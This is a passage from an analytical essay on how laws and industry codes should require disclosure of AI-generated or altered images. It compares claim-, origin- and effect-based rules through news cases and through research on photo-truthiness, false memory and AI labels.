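India places its duties on platforms and toolmakers. A platform that offers AI tools must try to block content that falsely depicts a real person or event in a way likely to deceive, including by suggesting that an event happened when it didn't. Lawful synthetic content needs a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata. Large social networks must also ask users to declare synthetic content before posting it, verify the declaration and add the label.

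Under India's approach, a fake that makes a false record claim about a real event should be blocked, and realistic content that isn't deceptive enough to block should be labelled. A claim-based rule does nearly the opposite, since it allows a false record claim if the content is labelled and requires nothing for other content. India's approach is closer to the photojournalism codes, which ban synthetic news photographs and require labels on illustrations.

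An earlier draft would have required the label to cover a tenth of the visual area. In a submission on that draft, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) warned that the draft would apply to editing, captioning and translation with AI tools and stigmatise legitimate uses, especially by people outside the mainstream media. Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that the government dropped the fixed size and required only that the label be "prominent".

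In November, a separate government advisory asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including time-stamps on visuals and AI-generated content (Hindustan Times, *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals*, 2026). Visible time-stamps would also help with genuine but misdated footage, such as the Negros Oriental clip.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

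South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, Article 31(3) requires an "AI business operator" that provides deepfake output to tell users that AI generated it, in a way they can clearly recognise. The operator must consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of its main users when presenting the label, whereas the EU's similar concern for children and the elderly helps decide whether a label is necessary at all.

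For artistic or creative works, the Korean operator may present the notice so that it doesn't interfere with exhibition or enjoyment. Article 50(4) has nearly the same concession, and both change the form of the disclosure without removing the duty.

South Korea's labeling rule is less like a claim test than the EU's duty on deployers, and closer to China's visible labels. According to Board Stewardship's *South Korea's AI Basic Act Takes Effect, Sets Rules For Generative AI*, companies must label content that people can't easily distinguish from reality. A company that supplies AI-generated images can judge whether an image of a flooded street looks real, but it can't know whether the customer will print it above a news report or an essay about the year 2100.

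Many details remain unsettled in South Korea. The science ministry issued revised guidelines on 27 January, five days after the country's Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*. Anime News Network reports that companies making webtoons, Korean comics designed for phones, still don't know whether they must disclose AI used only for backgrounds or colouring. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,400), compared with €15 million in the EU. The government has said it will prioritise consultation over inspections and fines during the first year.

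## Whether the claim can be read from an image and its setting

Critics of a claim-based rule think nobody can reliably decide what a publisher is presenting a picture as, which was the First Circuit's objection in the Colgate case. Defenders answer that editors make this judgment daily and that the FTC made it in that case. Real cases are a better guide than hypotheticals about bed sheets, because in real cases the publishers had something to gain and the audiences reacted.

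### A spy story with invented surveillance pictures

On 21 July 1989 the American network ABC reported on its evening news that the government was investigating a diplomat, Felix Bloch, for espionage. ABC's correspondent said intelligence sources had a videotape of Bloch passing a briefcase to a KGB agent in Vienna. Viewers saw two grainy black-and-white stills that looked like frames from the tape, but ABC's technicians had made them.

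ABC's guidelines required the word "simulation" on the screen. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1989) reported that an associate director pressed the right button about ten seconds late, after the report had moved on to a street scene. ABC corrected the next feed, half an hour later, but its newsmagazine *20/20* ran the uncorrected version that night. The anchor, Peter Jennings, apologised the following Monday.

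A reasonable viewer would infer that ABC had the tape. A report that anonymous sources have a tape leaves room for doubt, but apparently seeing the tape removes most of that doubt. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) shows that Bloch was still uncharged at the end of August, and prosecutors never charged him. If AI had made the stills, claim-based, origin-based and effect-based rules would all have required disclosure from the first frame. Nobody at ABC had trouble reading the claim, since the guidelines had already settled the matter and the mistake was pressing a button late.

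### A dead man's voice

The 2021 documentary *Roadrunner* is about the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018. It includes a few lines that Bourdain wrote but never recorded, which the director, Morgan Neville, generated in Bourdain's voice with AI software. Neville did not disclose this in the film, and the public learned of it when he mentioned it in an interview.

Viewers would infer that somebody had recorded Bourdain saying these words. They would be right that the words were his, so the case resembles the copied testimonial letter that Warren thought acceptable. If Neville had shown the text on the screen, or had an actor read it, few people would have objected. But a voice also conveys how the speaker felt. Software generated the tone here, and an audience that knows Bourdain killed himself will listen closely to it.

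The broad version of a claim-based rule therefore requires disclosure. The strict version doesn't, because nobody stated that the lines were recordings. An origin-based rule also requires disclosure, but an effect-based rule probably doesn't, unless a false impression of a dead man's mood counts as a harm.

The documentary trade has since taken a position through the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of producers and researchers who find and license old footage. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance* reports that one of the group's directors, Stephanie Jenkins, had discovered that producers were making false historical footage with AI, with little or no disclosure. The group's open letter, *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, describes an "implicit promise" to audiences that "what is presented as authentic media"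 is authentic. This promise is almost the broad version of a claim-based rule, and the letter agrees with Currie rather than Carroll about what audiences expect from documentary pictures.

The guidelines followed in September 2024, and PetaPixel's *Guidelines Aim to Help Documentary Filmmakers Using Generative AI Tools* (2024) reports that a group of more than 300 people was behind them. The guidelines do not reject AI. The Hollywood Reporter India's *As Documentary Producers Release Guidelines for Generative AI, a Multi-Year Initiative Begins* describes a preference for primary sources and points for filmmakers to consider when they use AI.

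In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the founders describe the promise differently, as the belief that "what is being presented as truth is in fact true". *Roadrunner* kept that promise but broke the one in the open letter. Consent is a separate question. In the Producers Guild of America's *Tool Kit Archival Producers Alliance* (2025), a co-director of the Alliance praises filmmakers who use AI tools "consentfully", but an audience can't tell what it is hearing from a subject's or heir's consent.

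### Protesters who did not exist

In 2023 Amnesty International used AI-generated pictures of Colombian protesters in social media posts about human rights abuses. A small note in the bottom left corner of the pictures read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence". According to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*, one of the accounts had more than a million followers, and campaigners objected that such pictures could discredit human rights defenders. Amnesty took the pictures down.

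Amnesty had a serious reason for avoiding photographs. It told reporters that many protesters had covered their faces for fear of the security forces, and that showing real faces would have exposed people to reprisals (USA Art News, *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors*). It deliberately left imperfections in the pictures and, according to Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*, chose vivid colours and a more artistic style so that people could tell them from photographs.

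People who read the note would take the pictures as illustrations. People who missed it would probably take them as photographs, because they expect a human rights organisation to publish evidence, and on a phone screen vivid colours are a weak hint that a picture is not a photograph. The note's wording is enough to withdraw the record claim, so under a claim-based rule the only doubt is whether the foreseeable audience would notice it. An origin-based rule raises the same doubt about whether the note is large enough. Under an effect-based rule, an authority would have to decide how much it matters if people who correctly believe that police abused protesters also mistakenly believe that the person in the picture was one of those protesters.

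None of the three rules would have spared Amnesty the criticism. The campaigners' main complaint was that an organisation that relies on documentation shouldn't use invented scenes at all, not that they had been fooled. A disclosure rule doesn't address that complaint.

### The child in the boat

After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in 2024, an AI-made picture of a crying girl in a boat, holding a puppy, spread on X and Facebook. People posted it with very different words:

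- One user called it "a picture of a little girl and her puppy" and the girl a victim of Helene. Full Fact's *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024) found similar captions that placed her in North Carolina.
- Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, wrote: "This picture has been seared into my mind. My heart hurts."
- Buzz Patterson, a conservative columnist, wrote: "Our government has failed us again."

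Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* quotes all three. The first states a record claim, so even the strict version of a claim-based rule covers it. Kremer's post says nothing about the girl, but the broad version easily covers it because hardly anyone's heart hurts for a child they know is imaginary. Patterson's is the hardest case because a cartoonist could put the same sentence under a drawing. But under a photorealistic picture, in the week of the flood, most readers would take the girl to be one of the people the government had failed.

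OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) reports that X users added a note saying the picture was probably AI-made, and that Senator Mike Lee, among others, deleted his post. Kremer kept hers, writing, "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter." The technology site 404 Media described a group of people who shared the picture knowing it was AI-made and didn't care, because it captured a mood that was politically useful to them.

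This defence treats the picture as an emblem, which some pictures are, but Kremer first shared it as a record of a real event, and readers responded to it as one. On Viebahn's account of commitment, she couldn't change what she had publicly committed herself to by later deciding that the picture's truth didn't matter. She also still called it a "photo". Someone who posted the picture for the first time after the note appeared, with words like "this is how it feels", would have a much better case.

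A claim-based rule should not penalise Kremer for the first day, when she may not have known where the picture came from, but it would require her to disclose once she knew. An origin-based rule gives the same result. An effect-based rule has a separate difficulty, because children did suffer in the flood. The false parts were the particular child and perhaps the suggestion that federal agencies had abandoned her.

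### Official pictures, altered

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. The homeland security secretary's account posted a photograph in which she looked composed. About half an hour later, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), the White House posted an altered version on X that showed her sobbing. The White House named her in the post and called her a "far-left agitator". According to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026), the post did not disclose the alteration.

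Levy Armstrong's husband had filmed the arrest. She does not appear to cry in more than seven minutes of video, according to *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026). One of the agents, who was also filming her, can be heard assuring her that "we don't want to create a false narrative".

A White House spokesman, Kaelan Dorr, responded that "the memes will continue", a form of the usual reply that the picture was only an illustration. In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026), David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, said the administration's earlier cartoon-like pictures were plainly jokes, but the purpose of this one was "much more ambiguous". In the same article Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, said people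 who are always online would instantly see a meme, while "your grandparents" might not, because it looks real.

Henry's remark is an honest account of an audience that disagrees about what it is looking at, and critics of a claim-based rule could quote it. But the post came from an official account, announced a real arrest on the day it happened, and named a real person. A reasonable member of the public would take the image as a photograph of that arrest, and a publisher that knows half its audience will do so can't defend the post by pointing to the half that won't. All three rules require disclosure. Under a claim-based rule, a notice that AI had added the tears would have been enough, since the rest of the picture was a genuine record.

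The picture's origin was harder to establish than its claim. The Intercept ran the picture through Google's SynthID detector, which first indicated that Google's AI tools had altered it. A later test classified it as authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. The unaltered photograph and the husband's video showed that the picture had been altered, without relying on the watermark.

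Enhanced pictures raise a different problem. Somebody used AI to sharpen a blurry video frame of the shooting of Alex Pretti. Senator Dick Durbin displayed a version of the result, in which an agent has no head, during a speech on the Senate floor that he then posted on X. His office said it regretted that staff had not realised the picture was "slightly edited", according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026).

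Everybody who shares an enhanced frame presents it as a clearer record, so the presentation condition is easy to settle. It is harder to tell whether the software changed what the picture shows, but here it did. AFP reports that the image led some users to take Pretti's phone for a weapon. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, called it an AI-enhanced version of a real frame, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online*. The former Sky News presenter Kay Burley, who had also shared it, answered a critic by pointing to "the difference between photo and image", but no ordinary reader would have taken the word "image" as a warning.

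The news channel MS NOW aired an AI-enhanced portrait of Pretti that it had taken from the internet without noticing the edit. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) compares it with the original, and his shoulders are broader in the AI version. Critics accused the channel of making him look more handsome. A news portrait is meant to show what somebody looked like, and this one still roughly did. But people respond differently to attractive victims, so sensible editors could disagree about whether the change was material.

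### The verdicts compared

The table treats the 1989 pictures as if AI had made them. "Disclose" assumes that the publisher knew or ought to have known that the content was synthetic.

| Case | What a reasonable viewer would infer | Claim-based rule | Origin-based rule | Effect-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC's stills of Bloch | ABC has the surveillance tape | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
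| Bourdain's voice in *Roadrunner* | Bourdain recorded these words | Disclose (broad); no duty (strict) | Disclose | Probably no duty |
| Amnesty's protesters | An illustration, or a photograph if the viewer misses the note | Note is enough if people notice it | Note is enough if it is large enough | Unclear |
| Helene child, "a victim" | A camera recorded this girl | Disclose | Disclose | Probably disclose |
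| Helene child, "Our government has failed us again" | Probably the same | Disclose (broad); no duty (strict) | Disclose | Unclear |
| Levy Armstrong in tears | She cried during her arrest | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Enhanced frame of the Pretti shooting | This is what the camera saw | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Enhanced portrait of Pretti | This is how he looked | Unclear | Disclose, unless minor edits are exempt | Probably no duty |

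The answers are most certain in the origin-based column, as supporters of that rule would expect, except in the portrait's row, where minor edits pose the usual difficulty. They are least certain in the effect-based column.

Four of the eight rows in the claim-based column show some hesitation. In two of them, it comes from the choice between the strict and broad versions, which lawmakers can settle in advance. Amnesty's row depends on whether people notice a label, and the portrait's on whether an edit matters. In these eight rows, it is rarely difficult to tell whether a publisher presents a picture as a record, which critics say nobody can do, though Patterson's caption comes closest to being a hard case.

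This result makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. The cases became public because many people took a picture for real or a newsroom admitted a mistake, so they are bound to be clearer than average. Fact-checkers don't examine a health website that puts an AI-made picture of a hospital ward above an article on waiting lists. Readers may never have considered whether the picture shows a ward with long waits or just a ward. A claim-based rule gives its least certain answers for dull pictures like this one, but the reliance condition will usually excuse the publisher because nobody is using the picture to learn anything.

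A more basic worry is that even if one careful reader can reach a confident verdict on every row, a hundred readers might not agree.

### How often people misread the setting

The best-known evidence concerns satire. In Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*, the communication researchers Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019) describe their surveys of Americans about true and false political stories that were circulating widely on social media. Many of the false stories came from satirical sites, and many people believed them. According to Mbakwe's *Fact-checking website cracks down on Christian satire site Babylon Bee*, the sample was 800 people.

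Critics objected that the survey had paraphrased the stories, so respondents never saw the headline on the satirical site. The survey shows that satirical stories leave people with false beliefs, but not that people misread satire when they see it in its setting, which is what matters under the reasonable-reading standard. The stories were also text, so the survey did not test how people read images.

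Earlier research that the article mentions poses a bigger problem for the standard. Conservative viewers regularly took Stephen Colbert's parody of a conservative television pundit as sincere, even though it aired on a comedy show with a laughing audience. If misreadings follow political lines, "a reasonable member of the foreseeable audience" may not have a single reading of a post, and an official could pick whichever reading suited them. The satirist with the flooded street and the mayor's new pool would face this risk, since the mayor's supporters and opponents may read the post differently.

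Pictures can make satire harder to recognise when the satirist also copies the setting. On 1 April 1989 *Almost Live*, a comedy show in Seattle, interrupted its own programme with a man who looked like a news reporter and a faked scene of the Space Needle lying on the ground. Many people in Washington state panicked, according to the television station THV11. The show's regular viewers may have seen that it was a joke, but the only other clue was the date. A claim-based rule can handle this case without deciding whether it was funny, because the writers deliberately copied the way television presents records of real events.

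Satire labels do seem to work. Garrett and colleagues tested several kinds of warning and found that marking an article as satire was "uniquely effective" at making people believe and share the stories less. Readers valued the warning but thought the source less credible, which a satirist might reasonably refuse to accept. The finding also doesn't refute Judge Mendez's point that a compelled notice ruins the joke.

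The evidence on how people interpret television is older. The Los Angeles Times' *Viewers Found to Confuse TV Entertainment With News* reports a survey of 1,250 American adults by the Times Mirror company, taken three weeks after the Bloch broadcast. Half thought *America's Most Wanted*, which staged re-enactments of crimes, was a news programme, and 28% thought it was entertainment. Among people under 30, 65% called it news, compared with 41% of those aged 50 or over. Of all respondents, 49% approved of news programmes staging events with a clear label, and 44% disapproved.

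Viewers can disagree about a programme's category and still understand its pictures the same way. Someone could call *America's Most Wanted* news and know that actors were playing the criminals. But the survey suggests that publishers shouldn't expect viewers to learn much from which department makes a programme. Later that year NBC News stopped re-creating events on its programme *Yesterday, Today and Tomorrow* and planned to hand the show to the network's entertainment division, a move that the Los Angeles Times' *Just the Facts, Please* welcomed. In the August survey, 18% had called the programme news and 14% entertainment, while most people couldn't place it. Stopping the re-creations would have changed what viewers took from the screen, but moving the show to another division probably would not have.

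No one seems to have published a direct test of whether people agree on what an image claims in a given setting. A simple experiment would show people the same synthetic pictures with different captions and on different kinds of page, ask whether the publisher is presenting each as a picture of something that happened, and measure how often they agree. Viebahn and Wiegmann's study of pictorial lies is related, but its results concern the word "lie" more than how people read ambiguous settings. Until someone runs the experiment, both the critics' pessimism and the defenders' confidence rest on anecdote, though the defenders have the advantage that newsrooms have applied their distinction for decades.

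### A presumption for realistic pictures of news

If readers sometimes disagree, a rule can specify whether unclear cases count for or against the publisher. For example, it could treat a photorealistic picture or recording as a record if it shows a newsworthy event, or an identifiable person doing something, unless the audience can tell from the setting that it is not one.

Such a presumption would make the broad version of a claim-based rule much easier to apply. An official would no longer have to show what "Our government has failed us again" implied about the girl in the boat. The flood was in the news and the picture looked like a photograph, so Patterson would have to point to something in the post that showed readers it wasn't real, and it contained nothing like that. Dorr's remark about memes would not help, because it came later and was not in the post. Amnesty could point to its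 note and argue that it was large enough. The presumption would also cover a picture without an informative caption, such as the one Donald Trump's account posted in September 2026 of his meeting with Xi Jinping on the tarmac. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*, somebody appears to have digitally removed both first ladies.

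The justification is the one Warren gave for advertisers who deliberately come close to prohibited conduct. A publisher illustrating a current event can easily avoid this by, for example, using a drawn style, an impossible detail or a two-word caption.

Three of the four original uses of the flooded street picture get the same answer as before. The news editor has to disclose. The essayist doesn't, because the essay is about 2100 and the picture shows no newsworthy event, and neither does the insurer, whose street has no name or date. The answer changes for the satirist if the town has just had heavy rain. The pool joke then has to be visible enough for viewers to see that the picture is part of it. This is a burden, but a lighter one than a compulsory notice.

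The presumption doesn't help with Pretti's portrait, because nobody doubts that MS NOW presented it as a record. That case would need a second presumption, for instance that any generated change to the face or body of a person in the news is material. The European Commission already treats AI changes to body shape as edits that need a mark. People can also still argue about what is "newsworthy", since a town's flood is news for a week in the region and perhaps for an afternoon elsewhere.

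The legal objection is harder to answer. In the United States, the government normally has to prove that a restriction on speech is justified. A law that presumed a political post to be a false record until its author showed otherwise would invite the same challenge that defeated California's AB 2839. A milder rule, under which the publisher would only have to point to the cue in the setting and the authority would still have to prove that a reasonable viewer would have missed it, might survive, at least in advertising. Platforms and newsrooms can adopt the stronger rule without these difficulties.

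This presumption also brings a claim-based rule closer to existing platform rules. TikTok and YouTube already ask uploaders to disclose realistic AI content, and a claim-based rule would now require nearly the same for pictures of current events. Only the platforms' rules require labels on fiction, product scenery, imagined futures and generic pictures of no particular event.

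## Whether illustrations mislead when nobody presents them as records

A claim-based rule leaves the essayist's flooded street and the insurer's advertisement unlabelled, on the assumption that a picture does little harm if nobody offers it as evidence. But since 2012 psychologists have repeatedly found that a picture can make a statement seem truer even when it has no bearing on whether the statement is true. If illustrations shift beliefs in this way, the rule may exempt a real harm, and lawmakers need to know whether AI pictures cause more of it than other pictures do.

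### A bowl of macadamia nuts

The research began with photographs that give no evidence for the statements beside them. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, describe four experiments with students in New Zealand and Canada. In the first two, 92 and 48 students saw celebrities' names one at a time and had to decide quickly whether a statement about each person was true. The statement was "This famous person is alive" for half the students and "This famous person is dead" for the other half. Half the names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, such as the New Zealand politician John Key at a podium. When the names were unfamiliar, the photographs made students more likely to answer "true", whether the statement was that the person was alive or that the person was dead.

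In the last experiment, 70 students judged whether trivia statements were true. Some statements appeared with a photograph, such as one of macadamia nuts beside "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". The students again answered "true" more often with a photograph, mostly for the difficult statements. They received no instructions on how to interpret the pictures. A photograph of nuts in a bowl is a record of those nuts, but nobody could take it for a record of their ancestry, so here it served as an illustration.

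There are two main explanations. People may treat any photograph as slight evidence, and so give even an illustration some of the authority of a record. Or the picture may make the statement easier to think about, and people mistake that ease for truth. The second explanation has more support. In another of the 2012 experiments, with 54 students, short verbal descriptions of the photographs ("white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium") raised agreement about as much as the photographs did.

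Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, tested the explanations against each other on 1,200 people, using predictions such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses". No photograph can be evidence of a price three months from now. If people treat photographs as evidence anyway, a picture of either product should raise agreement. If ease matters instead, a picture of the shrimp should raise agreement, because readers think about the first product first, and a picture of the roses should lower it. In the first experiment, people accepted 58% of predictions shown with a photograph of the first product and 53% of those shown without a photograph. Photographs of the second product lowered agreement when the first was easy to imagine. Both results fit the ease explanation.

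The essayist's illustration of a street in 2100 resembles these price predictions, since it cannot be evidence of something that hasn't happened. It may still make the essay's forecast feel more likely. If Zhang and colleagues are right, though, it does so the way a vivid paragraph might, without making readers think they have seen proof.

### How large the effect is

Related photographs can make statements seem truer, but the effect is small and depends on circumstances. In *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, King-Nyberg (2025) puts its typical size in earlier studies at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and warns that the true figure may be lower because journals tend to publish positive results. King-Nyberg's thesis covers six preregistered experiments. In the fourth, 202 students judged 66% of statements true when they had seen a related photograph and 63% when they hadn't. The fifth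 found no reliable effect. In the standard procedure, 12 of the 56 statements seemed less true with a photograph than without one. Repetition had a much larger effect than photographs. In the fourth experiment, participants who saw the statements twice judged 73% of them true, compared with 56% among those who saw them once.

The effect also seems to depend on contrast. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, by Newman, Garry and colleagues, reports three online experiments with about 200 people each, with effects of 0.13 to 0.20 standard deviations when participants saw some statements with related photographs and some without. When each participant saw only one kind of item, there was no measurable effect, although King-Nyberg notes that this design may have been too weak to detect one. An illustrated post in a feed of plain text might therefore gain a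 little credibility, while a magazine that illustrates every article might gain none. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues found no increase in "true" answers when they added photographs to a test of memory for misinformation.

When the effect does occur, it can last. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) describes an experiment in which people judged the same statements again 48 hours later, without pictures. The statements that first appeared with photographs still seemed truer.

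### AI pictures beside false headlines

Recent experiments with AI images mostly don't test whether illustrations mislead, because the participants probably took the pictures for records. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI images that imitated photographs and 20 true headlines with real photographs, without telling them which images were which. Participants rated how realistic each image was and how much evidence it gave for its headline, and later rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. Average belief was 4.1 for the false headlines and 4.8 for the true ones. Among the false headlines, each extra point of perceived realism was associated with about a third of a point more belief, and each extra point of evidence strength with slightly less.

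These figures come from participants' own ratings, so they don't show that realism caused belief. Someone who finds a headline plausible may also see its picture as better evidence. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of AI, because every false headline had an AI image and every true one had a genuine photograph. The headlines imitated Facebook news posts about subjects such as accidents and natural disasters. Under the broad version of a claim-based rule, a photorealistic picture in that setting counts as a record claim, so the publisher would have to disclose that it is synthetic.

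In *Too Good to be False*, a study of 253 people, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that highly realistic AI images made misinformation more credible than less realistic ones did, mainly because participants saw the realistic images as portraying reality. Presenting an image as a record invites the same mistake, so the study is probably better evidence for requiring disclosure of false records than for extending the duty to illustrations.

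Even images and video falsely presented as records aren't always more credible than plain text. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, gave 982 Americans mock news articles that falsely reported either a missile strike on MH370, the Malaysian airliner that vanished in 2014, or a peace deal between Putin and Zelensky. Some participants read only text, some saw an AI-made still, and some saw genuine video taken out of context. Format made no difference to the credibility of the airliner story. For the peace deal, the misused video was more credible than text, and the AI images rarely did better than either. Participants saw these images in December 2023, and today's generators might produce more convincing ones.

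### Remembering the scene and forgetting where it came from

People can understand that a scene is a reconstruction and still remember it later as something that happened. BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* explains this using the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. When other people suggest an idea, we picture it, later forget where it came from, and may then mistake it for our own experience. Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error. It is a serious objection to a claim-based rule, because the rule depends on what people understand when they see a picture, and a false belief may form only later, when they have forgotten the context.

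Altered pictures can certainly distort memory. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people 24 images, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. Depending on the group, this set contained the same images again, versions that AI had edited, or AI-made videos based on one or the other. The edits changed 12 of the images, for example by removing melting ice or adding a military vehicle. The researchers then asked what the originals had shown. The average number of false memories about those 12 images was:

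| Second set | False memories out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Unedited images | 2.3 |
| AI videos of unedited images | 2.8 |
| AI-edited images | 3.8 |
| AI videos of AI-edited images | 4.6 |

People in the last group were also more confident in their false memories than people who saw the unedited images.

Participants knew that software had processed the second set of images, because the researchers called them "filtered" and labelled them "AI-enhanced image". But nobody told participants that the content had changed, and both terms suggest a clearer picture of the same scene. The researchers were therefore presenting the edited images, at least by implication, as records of what they had already seen. A claim-based rule would require the publisher of such images to disclose the changes, and the label "AI-enhanced" would not be enough to correct the false part of the claim.

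The results also suggest that AI involvement matters less than false content. AI-generated videos of unedited images produced only a slight increase in false memories, which may have been chance. Edits made without AI can also have strong effects. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which half the participants developed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake childhood photograph and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews.

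Fiction can leave a kind of false memory. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* describes a 2023 study at University College Cork in which nearly 440 people watched deepfaked film clips, and around half then misremembered the films. But these false memories were about what the films contained, a factual matter that the clips misrepresented. The study doesn't show that people come to believe a film's story.

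By contrast, realism did not make the history more convincing in the experiment closest to an openly synthetic reconstruction. Soto-Sanfiel and Fu (2026), in *Deepfaking the Past*, had 332 Americans either read a first-person account by Albert Einstein or Marie Curie, or watch a deepfake of the scientist telling it. Few viewers can have mistaken the video for archive film. Viewers remembered less than readers and found the account less true, both immediately and a week later, and their belief fell more over the week. Perhaps they found the video less convincing because they noticed that the speaker was artificial.

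The researchers in these experiments never showed people a realistic scene, told them plainly that it was a reconstruction, and asked weeks later whether they had seen real footage. Without that direct test, the objection is plausible but unproven. It would also apply to the re-enactments in *The Thin Blue Line*, which a viewer might remember years later as real footage of the killing.

### Is AI the cause?

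The photographs in the 2012 experiments were ordinary, so the truthiness effect does not depend on AI. Derksen makes the same point in *Stock Photos Can Take Your Intuition Down the Dark Alleys of Truthiness* about the stock pictures that accompany most online headlines. The health website's AI-made picture of a hospital ward may make the article below it, on waiting lists, seem slightly truer, but a stock photograph of a ward would probably do the same, and so might a good description of one. If that influence justified a label, all three would need one.

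An AI label would also be poorly matched to the problem. It identifies who or what made a picture, but the reader's mistake is to treat an irrelevant picture as support for a statement. Getting people to look critically at pictures would be a more relevant remedy. Guo and colleagues asked one group of participants to rate the images before judging the headlines. That group believed the false headlines slightly less than a separate group who did no rating (4.1 against 4.4), and believed the true ones just as much. How labels affect belief is a separate question, but a warning doesn't necessarily cancel a picture's influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, viewers' judgments of a man's guilt still reflected a deepfake after they had been told it was fake.

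AI may make things worse by making suitable pictures easy to get. A generator can produce a picture that matches the headline exactly, while someone searching a photo library has to settle for whatever is there. A picture has to be related to a statement to make it seem truer, and a closer match may have a stronger effect. Publishers can also produce and repeat such pictures in large numbers. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, found that repetition makes images more credible, but this held for both genuine and AI-made images.

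Realism could matter too, since people who remember a drawing also remember that it was drawn. But a realistic style doesn't always make the accompanying text more credible. *Visualizing pathogens* compared schematic and realistic scientific illustrations, and participants found the realistic ones more credible but did not believe the text beside them any more.

Misleading pictures often serve as evidence. *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, a 2020 analysis of false and misleading content about Covid-19, found that pictures or video explicitly served as evidence in 52% of the items. In most of those cases, the material was genuine but misdescribed. Manipulated pictures or video accounted for about 10% of all items and involved fairly simple editing. The sample predates today's image generators, so the share of synthetic material would be higher now. Still, the findings suggest that images falsely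 presented as records deserve more attention than decorative ones.

### The comparison that would settle it

To find a harm specific to synthetic illustrations, researchers would have to vary only how the picture was made. They could show each statement alone, with a drawing, with a stock photograph, with a photograph staged to match the statement, or with an AI picture of the same scene. They would present every picture as an illustration. They would measure belief in each statement immediately and some weeks later, and at the second session ask whether participants remembered seeing a record of a real event.

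If the AI picture raised belief or confused memory more than the matched staged photograph, something specific to AI images would be causing the extra harm. If the two had equal effects, and both had larger effects than the drawing, realism would be the cause, and the remedy would have to cover staged photographs too. If all the pictures had similar effects, there would be no case for singling out AI.

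Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this question directly. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* comes close, since its survey of more than 1,300 people showed both AI-made and human-made images beside true and false claims, but it mainly compared people who saw AI labels with people who didn't. *The influence of incorrectly labelled AI-generated images* (Grubbs, 2025) reports three truthiness experiments with images wrongly labelled "AI-generated", which test the effect of people's beliefs about a picture's origin rather than the effect of the origin itself. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, includes a 2021 memory experiment that compared text, text with a photograph, and deepfakes. All three versions contained misinformation about events, so that experiment concerned false records too.

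Comparing AI illustrations with staged photographs would require a very large study if the difference between them is small. King-Nyberg calculated that reliably detecting an increase in the photo effect from 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations would take thousands of participants in each group. A study of a few hundred people could therefore miss a modest difference. But a difference that takes thousands of people to detect would be a weak reason to label every synthetic illustration.

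## What viewers infer from a label and from its absence

An origin-based rule would label the essayist's AI picture of a flooded street, while a claim-based rule would not. Either choice can affect what people believe about that picture and those around it. Viewers who expect AI pictures to be labelled may take an unlabelled one for a photograph, and viewers who read a label as a warning may doubt a true article that appears below a labelled picture. Researchers have measured both effects, and the results differ between text, still images and video.

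### Text

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans to read a message, written by an OpenAI model, that supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to their willingness to share it. The AI label changed the shift by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error excludes a change of more than about two points either way. Disbelief doesn't explain the result, because more than nine in ten people in the labelled groups believed the label.

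The messages consisted mostly of reasons and evidence, which readers can weigh without knowing who wrote them. A photograph's value as evidence depends much more on how it was made, so this result is a poor guide to labels on pictures.

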